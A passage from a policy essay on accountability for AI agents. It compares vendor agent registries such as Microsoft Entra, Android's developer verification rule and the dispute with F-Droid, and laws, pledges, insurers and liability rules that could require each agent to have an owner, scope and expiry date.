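The figure does show that registering agents hasn't put customers off. Microsoft also tells its resellers that customers now want to know how to deploy AI securely and govern it consistently, and presents E7 as the basis for doing both. Amazon and Google offer registries and identity services for agents too. On this evidence, vendors seem willing to add records that take no effort and controls that customers pay for, so the prediction that they avoid safety features is wrong, or at least out of date. An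 expiry date takes effort and may annoy people who never asked for it, and none of the platforms compared earlier imposes one.

Builders can set up an agent in Copilot Studio or OpenAI's Agents SDK without naming an owner. Microsoft promises to connect agents on other companies' platforms without changes to their code, but an administrator has to choose what to connect, grant access and verify that the connection works.

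Vendors may also want to control the records. Anderson and Moore expected a platform company to neglect security while building its market, then add too much of it to lock customers in. Anderson's example was Passport, a Microsoft service that let people use one login for many websites. Participating sites had to run Microsoft software, and Anderson considered the service more an attempt to control the market than a security product.

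Entra's agent identities could give Microsoft a similar position. By the end of December 2026, Microsoft plans to provide them automatically for connected agents from Salesforce, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and several others. A company with agents on six platforms would benefit from a single list, and many companies already keep staff accounts in Entra. But leaving Microsoft would then be harder. A buyer who wants to keep that option should check that it can export each agent's owner, scope and renewal history in a form another product can read.

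### Android's check on developers

The largest test of a rule like this is on phones. Frey (2025) announced in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* that certified devices, which come with Google's services, would install only apps registered by developers whose identity Google had verified. By one count, reported in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026), these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China. The check happens when someone installs an app, not each time it runs, so it is slightly weaker than a check before every run.

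Frey, a Google vice president, said that criminals were publishing fake versions of real companies' apps and coming back with new ones after Google removed the first. Google had found over 50 times more malware in sideloaded apps, which are installed from internet sources outside its store, than in apps on Google Play. Frey also reported support from Brazil's banking federation and from ministries in Indonesia and Thailand.

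We can't tell from the 50-fold difference how much identity checks help, because Google has verified developers on Google Play since 2023 but also screens the apps there. Under the new rule, it confirms who the developer is without reviewing the app. For agents, the equivalent is an owner field that a computer checks, with no scope.

#### F-Droid's objection

F-Droid, a non-profit store that distributes only free and open-source apps, warned in September 2025 that the rule could effectively close it (Ticong, 2025, *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*). Many of its apps come from independent contributors. F-Droid said it could not force them to register with Google, or take over their apps' identities and register on their behalf, according to Android Authority. It also disputed the safety argument, because Google Play had repeatedly hosted harmful apps.

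A campaign called Keep Android Open objected to the registration requirements, which it lists as a fee, acceptance of Google's terms, government identification, evidence of the private key a developer uses to sign an app, and a list of all the developer's current and future app identifiers. The campaign argues that people bought Android phones believing they could run whatever software they chose.

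Google replied that sideloading would remain. F-Droid called that message "clear, concise, and false", according to TechSpot's *F-Droid says Google's new rules intentionally block free and open-source apps*. Matthew Forsythe, who manages Android app safety at Google, called the rule an "Accountability Layer" in a post quoted by TechRepublic's *Android Adds ‘Accountability Layer’ to Third-Party Apps*.

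#### Ways around the check

Google has since described several ways for developers and users to avoid full verification. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, described a free account that would let students and hobbyists share an app with up to 20 devices without showing government identification. Google later raised the limit to 50. Developers can also let an app store handle registration for them through new software tools. This option addresses part of F-Droid's objection, but each developer still has to agree to it.

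Experienced users can switch off the check on their own phones. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, describes the steps:

1. The user turns on an option in the phone's developer settings and confirms their identity to the phone.
2. They restart the phone.
3. They wait 24 hours.
4. They choose whether to allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

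People who install an app from a computer with Android's developer tools don't have to wait.

The delay makes sense for the fraud Google has in mind, in which a caller frightens somebody into installing a fake banking app immediately. An agent platform has less reason to copy it. Nobody was pressing the finance manager to build an invoice agent, and she would have built the same one after a day's wait. An agent platform also shouldn't offer the indefinite option, because a builder who chose it once would never face the check again. The seven-day option would be a better model for exceptions.

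Keverenge also mentions a poll in which 82% of *Android Authority* readers thought the procedure was overkill or made Android less open. Readers of an Android news site probably sideload far more than most people, so the poll measures how enthusiasts feel rather than how many users the rule affects.

#### What has taken effect

Google had planned to apply the rule to every app on certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from September 2026. Since it started on 30 September, the rule has applied only to apps from seven participating stores in those countries: Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, vivo and Transsion.

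*Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will extend the rule to every country from January 2027. Google will start with the same seven stores and add every other source over several months, including direct downloads and open-source stores. So as of early December 2026, the part of the rule that F-Droid fears most has not taken effect.

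Pogorelec reports that registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installs. Much of that high share required little from developers, because Google registers 99% of Google Play apps automatically, according to its *Android developer verification*. The remaining installs could be spread across a great many small apps with a few hundred users each. It is too soon to tell whether fraud has fallen in the first four countries.

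The rule also shows one solution to the two-vendor problem. If a single app store had required registration, some developers would have moved to another. Google put the check in the phone's software, where it can apply to every store, so once the rollout is complete, no store can attract developers by omitting it. No company has that kind of control over agent platforms. The nearest equivalent is a system that many agents need to access, such as the ledger, which could block any agent without a current record, whichever platform it was built on.

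That position also worries Google's critics, who argue that the rule gives Google a "kill switch" over any developer and routes every installation through its systems. The developers of LineageOS, a version of Android without Google's services, are calmer. In a passage quoted in *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification* (Holwerda, 2026), they accept that fraud is a real problem and think that restricting developers may be a convenient side effect of solving it this way. That seems fair, since Google's exceptions for hobbyists and experienced users are hard to explain if it wanted only control. But Google might have let an independent body keep the register if its only aim were to reduce fraud.

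### What small and anonymous developers lose

A large software company can complete Google's registration in an afternoon, and Google estimates that each app takes less than ten minutes. Registration is mainly a problem for people who can't safely give their names, such as the developer of an app for avoiding censorship, and for volunteers who don't want to sign a contract with Google to give software away. The hobbyist account requires no government identification, but its 50-device limit is too low for an app that a protest movement or a large school might use.

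Few of these drawbacks would arise inside the manufacturer, which already knows its employees' names. But if a public platform that lets anyone build an agent demanded a passport from everyone, it would exclude some legitimate users, and a determined criminal might pay somebody else to register.

An agent platform could require more proof of the owner's identity for more dangerous agents. It could accept a working email address for an agent that summarises public web pages, but require a verified person or company for one that sends payments. Google's limit on how many devices can install an app is easier to enforce, but a fake banking app can do a lot of damage on 50 phones.

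The dispute also suggests that a company should control its own run gate. If the vendor could cancel an owner's record, a billing dispute might shut down the invoice agent. Entra reduces this risk because the customer decides who is in its directory, though the customer still depends on Microsoft to run the directory.

### What the law requires

A law can change the two-vendor example by requiring both vendors to add the check at the same time. But no law or pledge in the table requires an agent platform to collect an owner, a scope and an expiry date.

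| Measure | Legal force | Closest match to the three fields |
|---|---|---|
| California's connected-device law | Binding since January 2020, for devices that connect to the internet | None |
| UK product security rules | Binding since April 2024, for consumer devices | A contact for reporting flaws and a stated period of security updates |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with registration and most deployer duties limited to high-risk uses | A named provider, human overseers and an intended purpose |
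| Secure by Design pledge from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Voluntary since its launch in May 2024 | None |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary guidance | Advice on accountable people and limits on tools |
| Agent-identity work at NIST | A proposed project in February 2026, with no legal duties | Identity and permissions |

California law requires manufacturers to give connected devices reasonable security. A device that people can log in to from outside their own network meets the standard if it comes with a unique password or makes the buyer create new login details before first use. Britain bans passwords that are the same on every device or easy to guess, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

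Bans on default passwords are easy to check because an inspector can buy a device and try the password. A regulator could test an agent platform just as easily by trying to run an agent with no owner. Whether owners understand their agents would be much harder to test, so a law would probably end up requiring only that the owner field be filled in.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a real owner. Companies that use high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, which is more than Entra requires of a sponsor. The EU's database of high-risk systems also records each system's purpose. The Act has a form of expiry too, because some of these systems need certificates that last at most four or five years before reassessment. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission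 proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. A company that screens job applicants with an agent should check which date now applies. The manufacturer doesn't need to, because matching invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

CISA asked software companies to pledge to show progress on seven goals within a year, including greater use of a second login step and fewer default passwords. Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign. The pledge imposes no penalties, and none of its goals concerns agents. A similar pledge to require an owner for each agent would probably attract the vendors that already require one.

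### Buyers, insurers and courts

A large buyer can act sooner than a legislature. It could create a test agent, remove the agent's owner from the staff directory and see whether the agent still runs that night, then write the result it wants into the contract. In the two-vendor example, if the number of customers who insisted on the run gate equaled the number who left because of it, the first vendor to add it would earn $11 million instead of $10 million.

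The buyer should do this test itself. Anderson describes how the American government evaluated secure computer systems it intended to use, under a standard called the Orange Book. Under later schemes, the vendor paid an outside laboratory and could look for the most lenient one.

Insurers might help smaller companies, which can't dictate contracts. Anderson and Moore explain that insurers can base premiums on how a company manages its systems, and can collect data on losses. They found the market underdeveloped in 2006, partly because one worm could hit thousands of policyholders at once. Orphaned agents look easier to insure in this respect, since an invoice agent with old tax codes at one manufacturer doesn't cause errors at another. But an insurer would need to know how often such agents cause losses, and nobody has good figures. In the meantime, a discount for completed owner fields would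 encourage companies to fill them in, whether or not the named owner oversees the agent.

Liability could give vendors a stronger reason to add the check. Anderson and Moore cite the long-standing legal view that the party best able to manage a risk should bear it. The vendor can best make an expired agent stop, and the employer can best choose an owner who has time for the job. Splitting liability this way would be sensible, though hard to do after an incident in which both had failed. Making vendors liable for everything would go too far. Anderson and Moore doubted that even Microsoft could buy insurance for all the risks of its software.

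EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt revised product liability rules that treat software as a product. Individuals can claim compensation under these rules for harm such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data. The rules don't cover a company's cost of correcting its own ledger, so the manufacturer's claim would depend on its contract with the platform vendor, which the vendor usually writes.
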